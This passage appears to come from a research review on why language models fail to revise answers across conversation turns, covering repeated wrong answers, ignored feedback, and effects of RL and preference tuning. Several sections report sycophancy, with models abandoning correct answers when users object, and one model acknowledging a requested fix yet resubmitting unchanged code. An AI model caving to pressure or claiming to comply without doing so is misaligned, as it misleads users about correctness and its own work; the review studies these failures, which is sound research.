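| 0.5B | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

All four starting models were pretrained Qwen models without chat tuning, so preference tuning played no part in the change. The 15.4% figure is oddly low, since one distinct answer in five attempts would give 20%. Either these conversations were longer or some replies contained no usable answer.

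The researchers also trained a chat model themselves, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and looked at the problems it got wrong five times in a row. In nearly 70% of them, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Repetition is more common in this group than among all the problems the model first got wrong, because when the model varies its answers it sometimes finds the right one, which removes that problem from the group. The paper doesn't report the same figure for the model before training.

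In one pair of examples, both problems ask for a missing value $X$ in a repeating pattern of letter values. Before training, the model changed its guess after each rejection and worked out that the pattern repeats every eight letters, but it never reached the answer. After training, it matched the letters to the pattern without justification, solved $X - 3 = -1$, and repeated the same derivation word for word in the next four turns.

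The paper's explanation is that training concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to a certain problem. The chance that two independent attempts agree is

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \;\ge\; e^{-H(q)}$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. The bound holds because the left side is the average value of $q$, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which here is $-H(q)$. As the entropy falls, the minimum rate of agreement rises.

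Suppose a model gives one of three answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two attempts agree 38% of the time, and all five of five attempts agree 3% of the time. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03, those rates rise to 82% and 59%.

This calculation assumes that the model's earlier attempts and the words "try again" don't affect its next answer. Even then, a model that strongly favours one answer will keep giving it, so a high rate of repetition can occur without any influence from the earlier answer. Researchers could check for that influence by posing the same problem five times in separate conversations. If the model repeats itself just as often there, the earlier answer isn't causing the repetition.

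### Training with "try again"

The same study tested a possible fix that changes the model's input during reinforcement learning. When an answer is wrong, the software adds a message such as "Try again" and the model makes another attempt, with all its earlier attempts still in the input. A correct answer ends the conversation. This allows ordinary maths problems to be used for multi-turn training without human feedback.

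The reward favours early success and discourages repetition. If the model is correct at turn $t$ after giving $E$ distinct answers in $T$ turns, it earns

$$R = \gamma^t - \lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the reward for a correct answer on the third attempt is a quarter of the reward for one on the first, before the penalty. A model that gives the same wrong answer five times gets no reward for correctness and a penalty of $0.8\lambda$.

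The researchers trained five small models on maths problems, with and without the extra turns. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, on maths and on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Model | Maths: no RL | Maths: single-turn RL | Maths: "try again" RL | MMLU: no RL | MMLU: single-turn RL | MMLU: "try again" RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.9 | 74.8 | 83.6 | 52.3 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
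| Qwen2.5 3B | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 | 75.2 | 66.8 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 53.9 | 64.8 | 3.9 | 57.8 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8 | 86.7 | 92.2 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 82.8 |

Single-turn training made the models much better at maths, even if it also made them repeat answers more. On MMLU, two of the five models got worse. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would always find the right one within four attempts. Training with "try again" raised this score for every model, which fits with a greater readiness to switch answers and doesn't necessarily mean that the models knew more.

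Some of the advantage may also come from how the models were tested. The paper describes its single-turn baseline as making five independent attempts without feedback, while the "try again" models worked in sequence. But when all the models had the same number of turns, those trained over several turns still did better. The gains did not extend to every task. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, Llama 3.2 3B solved 44.5% of questions after single-turn training and 39.8% after "try again" training.

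During training, "try again" follows only wrong answers, so the model may learn to treat any such message as a sign that its answer was wrong. If a user says "try again" after a correct sum, the model might then give an incorrect one. The study did not test for this possible side effect of the feedback.

### Unchanged code and missed feedback

Some much newer models also resubmit old answers, though the rates vary widely. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On two coding benchmarks, 48% of the revisions by Qwen3 Coder Flash exactly matched the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. These are shares of revisions rather than tasks, so a task on which a model fails all five attempts counts four times, while one it fixes on the first revision counts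 once.

In one task, the models had to write a function that checks several bank accounts for a negative balance. The instructions mistakenly left out the function's name, but the feedback showed a failed test that called `any_account_below_zero`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the same code twice. On its fourth attempt it remarked on the mismatch, calling it "a copy-paste error", but kept the old name, and its fifth attempt was identical to its first.

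Exact matching misses revisions that change some details but keep the original fault. GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs, with instructions to decline off-topic questions. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, it answered, and then received feedback that it should have declined. In each revision, it still argued that painting matters and changed only the job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions. All five attempts failed because it never declined the question. When Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback, it added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

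To find such cases in bulk, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 list the changes each piece of feedback requested and check whether the next attempt made them.

| Result of the revision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met none of the requests | 186 | 22% |
| Met some of them, at least in part | 289 | 34% |
| Met all of them | 367 | 44% |

The 842 revisions cover coding, instruction-following and tasks that require specialist knowledge. A second Claude model labelled a sample and agreed with the first on 80% of it, but no human checked the labels, and some of the revisions came from Claude models. A revision could meet every request and still fail because it broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This was most common in tasks with many requirements.

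A model that gives good first answers isn't necessarily good at revising them. On one coding benchmark, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart when given five independent attempts, and 51.7 points apart when given feedback after each failure. Across 26 pairings of models and benchmarks outside coding, the gain from extra independent attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from feedback (−0.08, 95% interval −0.47 to 0.31).

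*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports more favourable results. On a set of naturally occurring cases, a large model resolved 89% of the problems with its answers when it saw the user's feedback and 70% when it did not. A small model resolved 53% with the feedback and 26% without it. Both models used the feedback, and the small one, which had more left to fix, gained more.

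Yen and colleagues' test put the task, the earlier attempts and the feedback into a single user message, so the old answers did not appear as the model's own turns, as they would in an ordinary chat. The test also compared finished models from different developers, so the gap between Qwen3 Coder Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could come from any part of their training, or from differences in size and general ability.

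### Vague and targeted requests

Whether a model improves its answer also depends on how much the user says. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, Yen and colleagues took the requirements that a first attempt had failed and measured the share that the best later attempt fixed. That share was 36.5% with five independent attempts and no feedback, and 34.4% when the model was told only that it had failed. It rose to 73.8% when a critic that knew the grading criteria gave feedback. Many failures to revise on these tasks therefore happened because the model did not know what the grader wanted.

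Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, compared vague and targeted requests to revise scientific ideas, code and maths over 12 turns. A vague request was to "improve" or "refine" the answer, while a targeted one might be to make an idea more surprising or explain each step of a proof in more detail. Each turn, the model saw only its last answer and the new request, not the original task.

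Researchers counted the two- and three-word phrases in each answer that had not appeared in earlier turns. When the models were asked to make an idea more novel, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4's phrases were still new at turn 12, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5 and less than 9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's answer was by then more than 16 times as long as its first, but almost all of it repeated phrases from earlier turns.

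Repetition of this kind isn't always harmful, because a model can repeat most of its wording while correcting the step that matters. On maths, Llama's share of new phrases fell to 1% when it was asked for more detail, but about 82% of its final answers were correct, its best result in any condition. Under the three vague requests, between about 16% and 44% were correct. The 82% is surprisingly high for an eight-billion-parameter model on olympiad problems, and a Gemini model did the grading, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

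On coding tasks, the models changed too much. When Claude Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked to make its code faster, the share of programs that passed the tests fell from 90% at the first turn to nearly zero by the fourth. The original task was no longer in its input, so it could easily lose requirements that were not obvious from the code. This should be less of a problem in an ordinary chat, where the first message stays in the input.

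### Keeping correct parts while missing corrections

Choi and colleagues measured keeping and changing answers separately, using logic puzzles in which a model works out, for example, who lives in each house and what they drink. The answer is a grid with one correct value per cell. After each attempt, a solver named up to four wrong cells and gave the right value for each, as in "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B over ten turns.

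All three models kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one answer to the next. But as the conversation went on, they applied a smaller share of the corrections, with the sharpest fall between turns five and nine. The share of wrong cells they fixed without being told about them also fell, eventually to below 10%. An overall score would mix these results together, even though leaving a cell unchanged is good only if the cell is correct.

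Some of the decline may be due to selection. Only unsolved puzzles still have wrong cells, so the later turns contain the puzzles each model finds hardest. To see how much the conversation itself contributed, Choi and colleagues regenerated each answer with only the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback in the input. With the full history, models kept more correct cells, but Gemma and Llama fixed fewer of the unmentioned errors. The history's effect on how often models applied explicit corrections varied by model. For Llama, it helped at first and hurt later.

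They also tried having the user edit the mistake directly in the model's answer, delete whatever depended on it, and let the model continue from there. On difficult science questions, Gemma's accuracy rose from 5.6% to 27.0% after nine rounds of ordinary feedback and to 53.2% with direct edits. GPT-5-mini played the user and wrote the edits, so it may account for part of the improvement. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models don't fully incorporate the feedback they receive, and ruled out high confidence, familiar data and complex reasoning as explanations.

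In Choi and colleagues' user study, 15 people worked on summaries of scientific papers. Some said that ordinary feedback led the model to change parts they had not mentioned and to undo changes they had already accepted. Models evidently preserve cells in a grid more easily than the wording of a paragraph.

### Giving up a correct answer under challenge

Models that ignore corrections can also abandon correct answers as soon as a user objects. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven leading models questions from MMLU and, when they answered correctly, presented an argument for a different answer. Depending on the model, they abandoned the correct answer in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases. Every model switched more often when the argument was attributed to the model itself, by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

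*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) challenged right and wrong answers in the same way. The two models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, and from a wrong answer to the right one 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. This gap could arise even if the models were equally likely to change right and wrong answers. With four options, a model that abandoned its wrong answer 42% of the time and picked at random from the other three would be correct in 14% of cases.

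Whether a model gives way also depends on how the user words the objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models with about 760,000 short exchanges, each paired with a version that left out the user's objection. Some objections asserted the opposite answer, and others expressed doubt without offering one. The models that gave way most to one kind were often not those that gave way most to the other, so a single rate does not describe how firm a model is.

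The same model can give way to a challenge and fail at a rewrite because the two tasks require different things. When a user challenges a multiple-choice answer, the model only has to apologize and give a new letter. For the Hawaii rewrite, it has to recast every sentence while the old ones are still in the input and can be copied. It can agree ("Of course, here is the new version") and then return much of the old post. Qwen3 Coder Flash did something similar when it acknowledged that the function name was wrong but kept it.

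Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found two opposing tendencies in the same models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. Seeing their own earlier answer made the models more confident in it and less willing to change it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. A request to begin every sentence with A contains no criticism, so it would trigger only the first tendency, while "That's wrong!" would trigger both. This would explain why a model might repeat its answer after the first message but change it after the second, although Kumaran and colleagues tested answers to questions, not rewrites.

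### Comparisons before and after preference tuning

Most of these results cannot show what preference tuning does, because *Seq@K*, *In-Place Feedback* and *Another Turn, Better Output?* tested finished models. The "Try Again" study compared models before and after training, but it used reinforcement learning rather than preference tuning. Three studies of how firmly models stick to their answers give better evidence, because they tested the same model after each stage of training.

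In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 MMLU questions that all their models answered correctly at first. They challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used maths and medical questions with increasingly strong rebuttals, the last of which included a citation.

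| Model | Challenge | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Short objection | 12% | 32% |
| OLMo 3 7B, pairs from two Qwen models only | Short objection | 12% | 35% |
| The same pairs with labels reversed | Short objection | 12% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Rebuttals | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Rebuttals | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Rebuttals | 53.4% | 48.0% |

Blank and colleagues' experiment with OLMo isolates preference tuning well because the official models before and after DPO differ only in that stage. Just 4% of the preference data consisted of multi-turn conversations. In a further run, they left those conversations out and used only pairs in which a large Qwen model had written the chosen answer and a small one the rejected answer. The rate at which the model abandoned correct answers rose to 35%. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than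 half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between chosen and rejected answers mattered.

The most informative test reversed the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones while keeping the prompts and texts the same. The tuned model then almost never gave way when challenged. The large Qwen model gave way 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the tuned model seems to have picked up this difference from answers that contained no challenge. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the tuned model's rate. Preference tuning on single messages can therefore make a model either more or less willing to change its answer, depending on which models wrote the chosen and rejected answers.

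Yang and colleagues found much smaller changes, in both directions. Their OLMo result rose by only 3.3 points, but the SFT model already gave way to the stronger rebuttals 60.5% of the time, which left less room for an increase. The two studies agree on Tülu 3, where Blank and colleagues also found a slight fall after the official DPO stage, and a rise to more than twice the SFT rate when they replaced that stage's answers with the two Qwen models' answers.

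*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) offers the best support for the idea that preference tuning commits a model to its answer. It measured how far the model's preferred option leads the second choice before any user objects. In Tülu 3, this lead grew during SFT and again during DPO, while accuracy changed much less. Models with larger leads changed their answers less often, because an objection of the same strength was no longer enough to overcome the lead. Single-turn training could plausibly produce this kind of firmness, but the finding concerns the choice between four letters.

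None of the three studies included a revision request. The challenged answers were correct, so even the near-zero rate after reversed labels isn't a fault in itself. Blank and colleagues' method would suit a test of revision requests. Researchers could keep the same SFT model and pairs, replace the objection with a request such as the Hawaii rewrite, and count the sentences the model leaves unchanged.

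## Why could training on single answers make revision worse?

Single-turn training could make revision worse in at least four ways. The model might stick to the kind of answer it learned to prefer, or lack practice with inputs that contain an earlier answer. It might also rely too heavily on text already in the conversation, or write longer first answers, which are harder to revise. Over-reliance on earlier text has the most experimental support, but it occurs in models after many kinds of training, and the experiments do not establish that single-turn preference tuning increases it.

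### Commitment to the preferred answer

Bolliger and Jäger proposed that DPO trains a model to commit to its first answer, but the loss only raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one for the original prompt. It has no term for repeating that answer after a new request. The change that training makes to the log-probability of such a repetition is

$$\Delta_{\text{repeat}} = \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1, y_1, x_2) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x_1, y_1, x_2)$$

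In the worked pair about Hawaii, a margin of 8 gave a loss of 0.371. Suppose that, before training, the model assigned a log-probability of −20 to repeating the lively post after the request about the letter A. After training, that figure could rise to −15 or fall to −25 without changing the loss. Commitment is therefore a claim that a change learned on opening requests generalises, in one particular direction, to revision requests that the training data did not contain.

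Some effects of single-turn tuning are likely to carry over to the second turn. If tuning makes lively travel writing more probable whenever the input mentions Hawaii, the sentences of the old post become more probable on turn two, but so do those of any other lively post, including a good rewrite. That would be a preference for a style, which is different from making the old post more probable because it is already in the conversation.

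DPO may also strengthen some parts of an answer more than others. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that a DPO-tuned model differs most from its reference model in the first tokens of an answer, and that the difference shrinks as the answer continues. Models trained on only the first half or less of each answer in the preference data did about as well as models trained on complete answers. Much of what DPO teaches may therefore be how to begin an answer. The beginning matters a great deal in a revision, because a model that opens with the first words of the old post can easily go on to copy the rest, which is in its input.

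Experiments in which users challenge a model's answer mostly suggest that models have no general commitment to their first answers. In Blank and colleagues' tests, OLMo 3 7B gave up correct answers more often after DPO, although reversing the preference labels almost eliminated the behaviour. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had already reported that chat assistants adapt their answers to users' weakly expressed beliefs. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest fall in LLaMA 2. Those suggestions came with the question, before the models had answered, so the result is better evidence of deference to users than of willingness to revise.

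### Do larger margins make second answers worse?

Bolliger and Jäger's margin offsets allow a rough test of the commitment explanation. If pushing the chosen answer away from the rejected one makes a model resist revision, pushing harder should make it resist more. Number the five sources of instructions from 0, the company that provides the model, to 4, the documents and search results. When source $i$ should prevail over source $j$, the two schedules set the offset to

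$$\delta_{\text{linear}} = 0.3\,(j - i), \qquad \delta_{\text{bilateral}} = 0.3\,(j - i)(4 - i)$$

| Source that should prevail | Conflicting source | Linear offset | Bilateral offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Developer | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Provider | Saved settings | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Provider | User's message | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Provider | Documents | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Developer | Saved settings | 0.3 | 0.9 |
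| Developer | User's message | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Developer | Documents | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Saved settings | User's message | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Saved settings | Documents | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| User's message | Documents | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | | **0.6** | **1.95** |

The bilateral offset is more than three times as large on average. With an offset $\delta$, each training step on a pair with margin $m$ pushes the two answers apart with a weight of $\sigma(\delta - \beta m)$. With a margin of 8 and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.31 under plain DPO, 0.45 with an offset of 0.6, and 0.76 with an offset of 1.95.

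The bilateral model scored 0.325 higher than the linear one on turn two, with almost the same drop. If larger margins caused more resistance, it should have scored lower. Plain DPO, which has no offset, scored only slightly above the bilateral model, so second answers did not get steadily worse as the offset grew.

The commitment explanation could still hold if the harm levels off once the offset is large enough. That would fit the similar drops, but it would not explain why the bilateral model's second answers were better. The offsets may also have differed more than the margins did. An offset is a target, and one of 4.8 with $\beta = 0.1$ requires a margin of 48, which training may never reach. The averages in the table also give all ten kinds of conflict equal weight, while the training data contained different numbers of each, along with about 2,000 pairs that had no offset. Most importantly,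 each schedule had only one training run, so the comparison weakens the commitment explanation but does not rule it out.

### No training on inputs that contain an earlier answer

A model could become worse at revision without learning to favour its old answers. Single-turn training never checks what the model does after a second user message, so its behaviour there can change unnoticed. DPO is meant to limit such changes by keeping the model close to its reference, but the limit applies only to the prompts in the training data. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from this objective:

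$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. Both terms are averages over prompts $x$ from $\mathcal{D}$. If every prompt is a single message, the model can move away from the reference model in two-turn conversations without lowering the objective.

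This explanation predicts that single-turn preference tuning will harm follow-ups of every kind, including new questions. It also predicts that single-turn SFT will do the same, because its data has the same gap, and that training on conversations before or during tuning will protect against the harm. Several earlier results fit these predictions: Bolliger and Jäger's turn-two scores fell during SFT, the weakest second turns came from models that went straight from pretraining to single-turn SFT, and extra conversations helped in *TurnWise*. But single-turn DPO also improved answers in conversation in *TurnWise*, and one I-SHEEP model gave good second answers after training only on single exchanges. A lack of conversations in the data therefore leaves second-turn behaviour open to change, but does not determine whether it gets better or worse.

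This explanation also doesn't predict copying. A model that had lost some of its ability to use a conversation might ignore the old Hawaii post and write a new one from scratch, with every sentence beginning with A but no mention of Waimea Canyon, which would fail the request by changing too much.

### Over-reliance on text already in the conversation

An earlier answer is long, fluent and on topic, and a language model works by continuing the text in its input. It may therefore follow the old answer even where the user's new message has made part of it wrong. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) states the resulting harm as an inequality. If $U$ is everything the user has written and $A$ is everything the model has answered so far, then on average

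$$p(\text{correct} \mid U, A) < p(\text{correct} \mid U)$$

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code that groups data using UMAP, a method for reducing data to a few dimensions. The user later wrote, "use t-SNE instead", naming a similar method. With its earlier answer in the input, the model switched methods but kept a distance setting meant for UMAP, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier answer, it wrote correct code. A count of repeated answers would miss this failure because the model did make the requested change.

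Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect on a larger scale. They took 2,973 finished conversations in which the user revealed a task piece by piece, replaced all the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that require calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding, where an earlier draft is often useful. One of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 0.149 lower overall.

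On pass-or-fail tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Chance probably accounts for some of these changes. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their strongest single-answer replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even with the sampling temperature set to zero.

The single-answer replacements covered 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task in one message. In 63.7% of these conversations, replacing at least one answer improved the result, although each conversation offered about six chances for an improvement. Most replacements changed nothing. An answer's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to its effect, so the harm did not come simply from following the latest answer.

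### How *Breaking Contextual Inertia* traced errors to earlier answers

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* attributes a much larger share of failures to earlier answers. Contextual inertia is the tendency to keep following earlier reasoning after new information has made it wrong. The paper turns school mathematics problems into two kinds of conversation. In one, the user adds the conditions over several turns. In the other, the user first gives the whole problem with some key values changed, then corrects those values one at a time.

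To trace errors, the researchers collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer. They included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it received all the correct information in one message. GPT-4o then read each conversation and assigned the failure to one of three causes:

- an earlier answer contained an error, and the model carried it forward;
- an earlier answer seemed correct but was misleading once new information arrived;
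- the model made a fresh mistake in its final answer.

Earlier answers accounted for roughly 70% to 90% of the failures. With two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and o3, the share was still above 70%.

One problem asks for the cost of John's physical therapy, which lasts six weeks with two two-hour sessions a week. Before the user gave the price, the model invented an insurance policy that covered 80% of the bill. When the user then gave the price, $125 an hour, the model correctly calculated a total of $3,000 but still applied the insurance and answered $600.

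The 70% to 90% figure may overstate how much earlier answers matter, because GPT-4o inferred the causes by reading the conversations, without any test of whether changing them changed the result. The figure also covers only problems that the model can usually solve, where fresh mistakes are uncommon anyway. Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing earlier answers. Their five models scored an average of 0.186 lower in conversation than with the whole task in one message, and removing the earlier answers recovered only 0.027, about a seventh of the loss. The two findings can both hold, because earlier answers can cause most of the errors while also preventing many others, so deleting them would not recover most of the loss.

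GPT-4o also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how closely the reasoning in the final answer matched the reasoning in the previous one. The match was usually strong, and the ratings were distributed similarly whether the history led to a right or a wrong final answer. A strong match is not necessarily a fault, since an answer that keeps the same steps and changes the numbers gets a 4, and a good solver does this when a user corrects a price. But the models followed bad reasoning about as closely as good reasoning, which suggests that they relied too much on the previous answer.

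However, the old answer seems to make repetition more likely but not inevitable. Accuracy on a single attempt was more than 20% lower in conversations with added conditions than in a single message, and 10% lower with corrected conditions. The chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts fell by less than 7% and by 2%, respectively. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a model whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% will still succeed at least once in eight attempts more than 99.9% of the time. But extra attempts would not have helped if the conversation history had fixed the model on a wrong answer.

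### Training with single-turn answers as anchors

The paper also trains models to follow earlier reasoning less when that reasoning is bad. It keeps only the conversations in which a model does worse than it would with all the correct information in one message. For each one, the model writes eight possible final answers, and reinforcement learning favours those with the highest reward:

$$R = V + \tfrac{1}{8}S, \qquad S = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid x_{\text{full}}, m_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

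$V$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $S$, the anchor, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model would give the new answer's $T$ tokens, $m_1$ to $m_T$, after reading $x_{\text{full}}$. $x_{\text{full}}$ is a single message with all the correct information and none of the earlier answers. In the therapy problem, the user never mentioned insurance, so a sentence about 80% coverage would be improbable and would lower $S$. Because $S$ cannot exceed 1, a correct answer always earns a higher reward than a wrong one.

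The next table compares the percentage of mathematics problems solved with this method and three alternatives. SFT used a correct single-message answer as the target after the full conversation. DPO used that answer as the chosen one and the model's own wrong answer as the rejected one. Ordinary reinforcement learning used only $V$.

| Model | Conditions | Before | SFT | DPO | Ordinary RL | RL with anchors |
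|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Added | 49.3 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Corrected | 60.3 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Added | 63.8 | 74.0 | 63.3 | 80.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Corrected | 66.9 | 69.4 | 52.2 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Added | 77.2 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | Corrected | 81.4 | 80.9 | 80.1 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Added | 47.0 | 56.8 | 55.9 | 60.8 | 64.9 |
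| Llama 3.2 3B | Corrected | 58.5 | 51.9 | 36.8 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

Corrected conditions are closer to a revision request than added conditions are. With corrected conditions, ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations raised accuracy by an average of 10.0 points, and the anchor added another 0.8. With added conditions, the anchor added 6.0 points.

The DPO results are the most surprising because all four models became worse at using corrections, even though the training pairs had an earlier answer in their prompts and rewarded the model for departing from it. Llama lost 21.7 points. Including earlier answers in the prompts is evidently not enough to make preference tuning improve revision. The decline may be partly because most of the training conversations involved added conditions, but DPO also did little for two of the four models on added conditions.

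After training with the anchor, final answers still matched earlier reasoning closely when that reasoning was good and matched it less when it was bad, as intended. Accuracy on problems given in one message barely changed, from 82.6% to 83.1% on average across six models. All four models in the table also improved on coding conversations, although the training data contained only mathematics. Qwen3 4B, for example, rose from 37.0% to 55.2%.

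A further experiment bears on whether models rely especially on their own earlier answers or on any text in the conversation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on conversations containing either their own earlier answers or the other model's. Averaged over the mathematics and coding tests, Qwen scored 57.2% after training on its own answers and 55.3% after training on Llama's. Llama scored 50.0% with its own and 49.8% with Qwen's. If each model relied especially on its own answers, training on the other model's should have helped much less. The small differences suggest that the models rely on whatever the conversation contains, although two small models may write similar solutions to school mathematics problems.

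The method suits tasks where a single message can state the whole request, making the earlier answers unnecessary. For the Hawaii item, that message would be a request for a blog post in which every sentence begins with A. A new post could earn a high reward without mentioning Hanauma Bay, but the user asked for a rewrite of the existing post.

The four models were also finished chat models before this training began, so their initial failures show that over-reliance exists, but not which stage of training produced it. The "Try Again" study found that single-turn reinforcement learning can make models repeat wrong answers more often, but comparable evidence for preference tuning is missing.

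### Longer first answers

Preference tuning often makes answers longer, and a longer answer gives the model more to revise. Suppose a model correctly rewrites each sentence of the Hawaii post with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. It will get all 12 sentences of a short post right 78% of the time, but all 24 sentences of a longer one only 62% of the time, even though its skill at rewriting each sentence is the same. If this explanation is right, tuning should hurt revision more when a request affects the whole text, and not at all when the first answers are equally long.

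Bolliger and Jäger's models do not show that pattern. On a test with conflicting instructions in plain text, the untrained baseline wrote the longest answers, averaging 5,045 characters, yet it had one of the smallest drops on MT-Bench. SFT shortened the average to 3,470 characters, but the drop widened. Plain DPO raised the average back to 4,887 characters, and the drop hardly changed. The linear and bilateral models had the largest drops, with answers averaging about 3,950 characters. Because these lengths come from a different test, they only roughly indicate how long the MT-Bench answers were. The Mistral model from He and colleagues also kept its turn-two score while its answers to another set of questions grew by 63%.

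Answers can also grow long because models rely too much on their earlier attempts. Laban and colleagues found that models' solutions grew longer with each attempt in a conversation, and they attribute this "answer bloat" to that reliance. In such cases, a shorter first answer might not help much, because the model could still carry a wrong assumption forward.

To separate the effect of earlier answers' content from that of their length, Li and colleagues replaced each answer with the word "Acknowledged", repeated to match the original word count. In 264 conversations, these long replacements raised the average score by 0.068 and one-word replacements raised it by 0.069, so the amount of text in the input made almost no difference. But filler contains nothing to rewrite, so the experiment does not test whether a long travel post is harder to revise than a short one.

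### Exchanging first answers between models

Researchers could separate the four explanations by having a model from before DPO and one from after it revise each other's first answers. They would tune a copy of an SFT model on single-turn preference pairs, then give both models the same opening requests. Each model would revise its own answers and the other's, following the same revision requests. These should be easy to check, such as a request to start every sentence with the letter A while keeping every place the post mentions.

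Compliance is the share of sentences that meet the new requirement, with a separate count of the places that survive. The researchers would also measure how much the presence of the old answer raises the probability of repeating it:

$$B = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log \pi(y_1 \mid x_1, y_1, x_2) - \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_1, y_1', x_2)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the old answer $y_1$, and $y_1'$ is a different answer to the same request, similar in style and length. If DPO has only made lively travel writing more probable, both terms rise and the change largely cancels. $B$ grows only if the model has become more likely to repeat $y_1$ because $y_1$ is in the conversation. Given Qi and colleagues' finding about early tokens, it makes sense to calculate $B$ separately for the opening sentence, because copying is easier to continue once it has started.

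| Explanation | Predicted compliance | Predicted $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the preferred answer | Lower after DPO, mainly when the tuned model revises its own answers | Higher after DPO, mainly for the tuned model's own answers |
| No training on inputs with an earlier answer | Lower after DPO, whichever model wrote the first answer | No consistent change |
| Over-reliance on earlier text | Lower after DPO, whichever model wrote the first answer | Higher after DPO, whichever model wrote the first answer |
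| Longer first answers | Lower for both models when they revise the tuned model's answers, but only for the text as a whole | Little change |

If length is the cause, the share of correctly rewritten sentences should stay about the same while the share of fully correct posts falls. The difference between the two models should also disappear when researchers compare answers of the same length.

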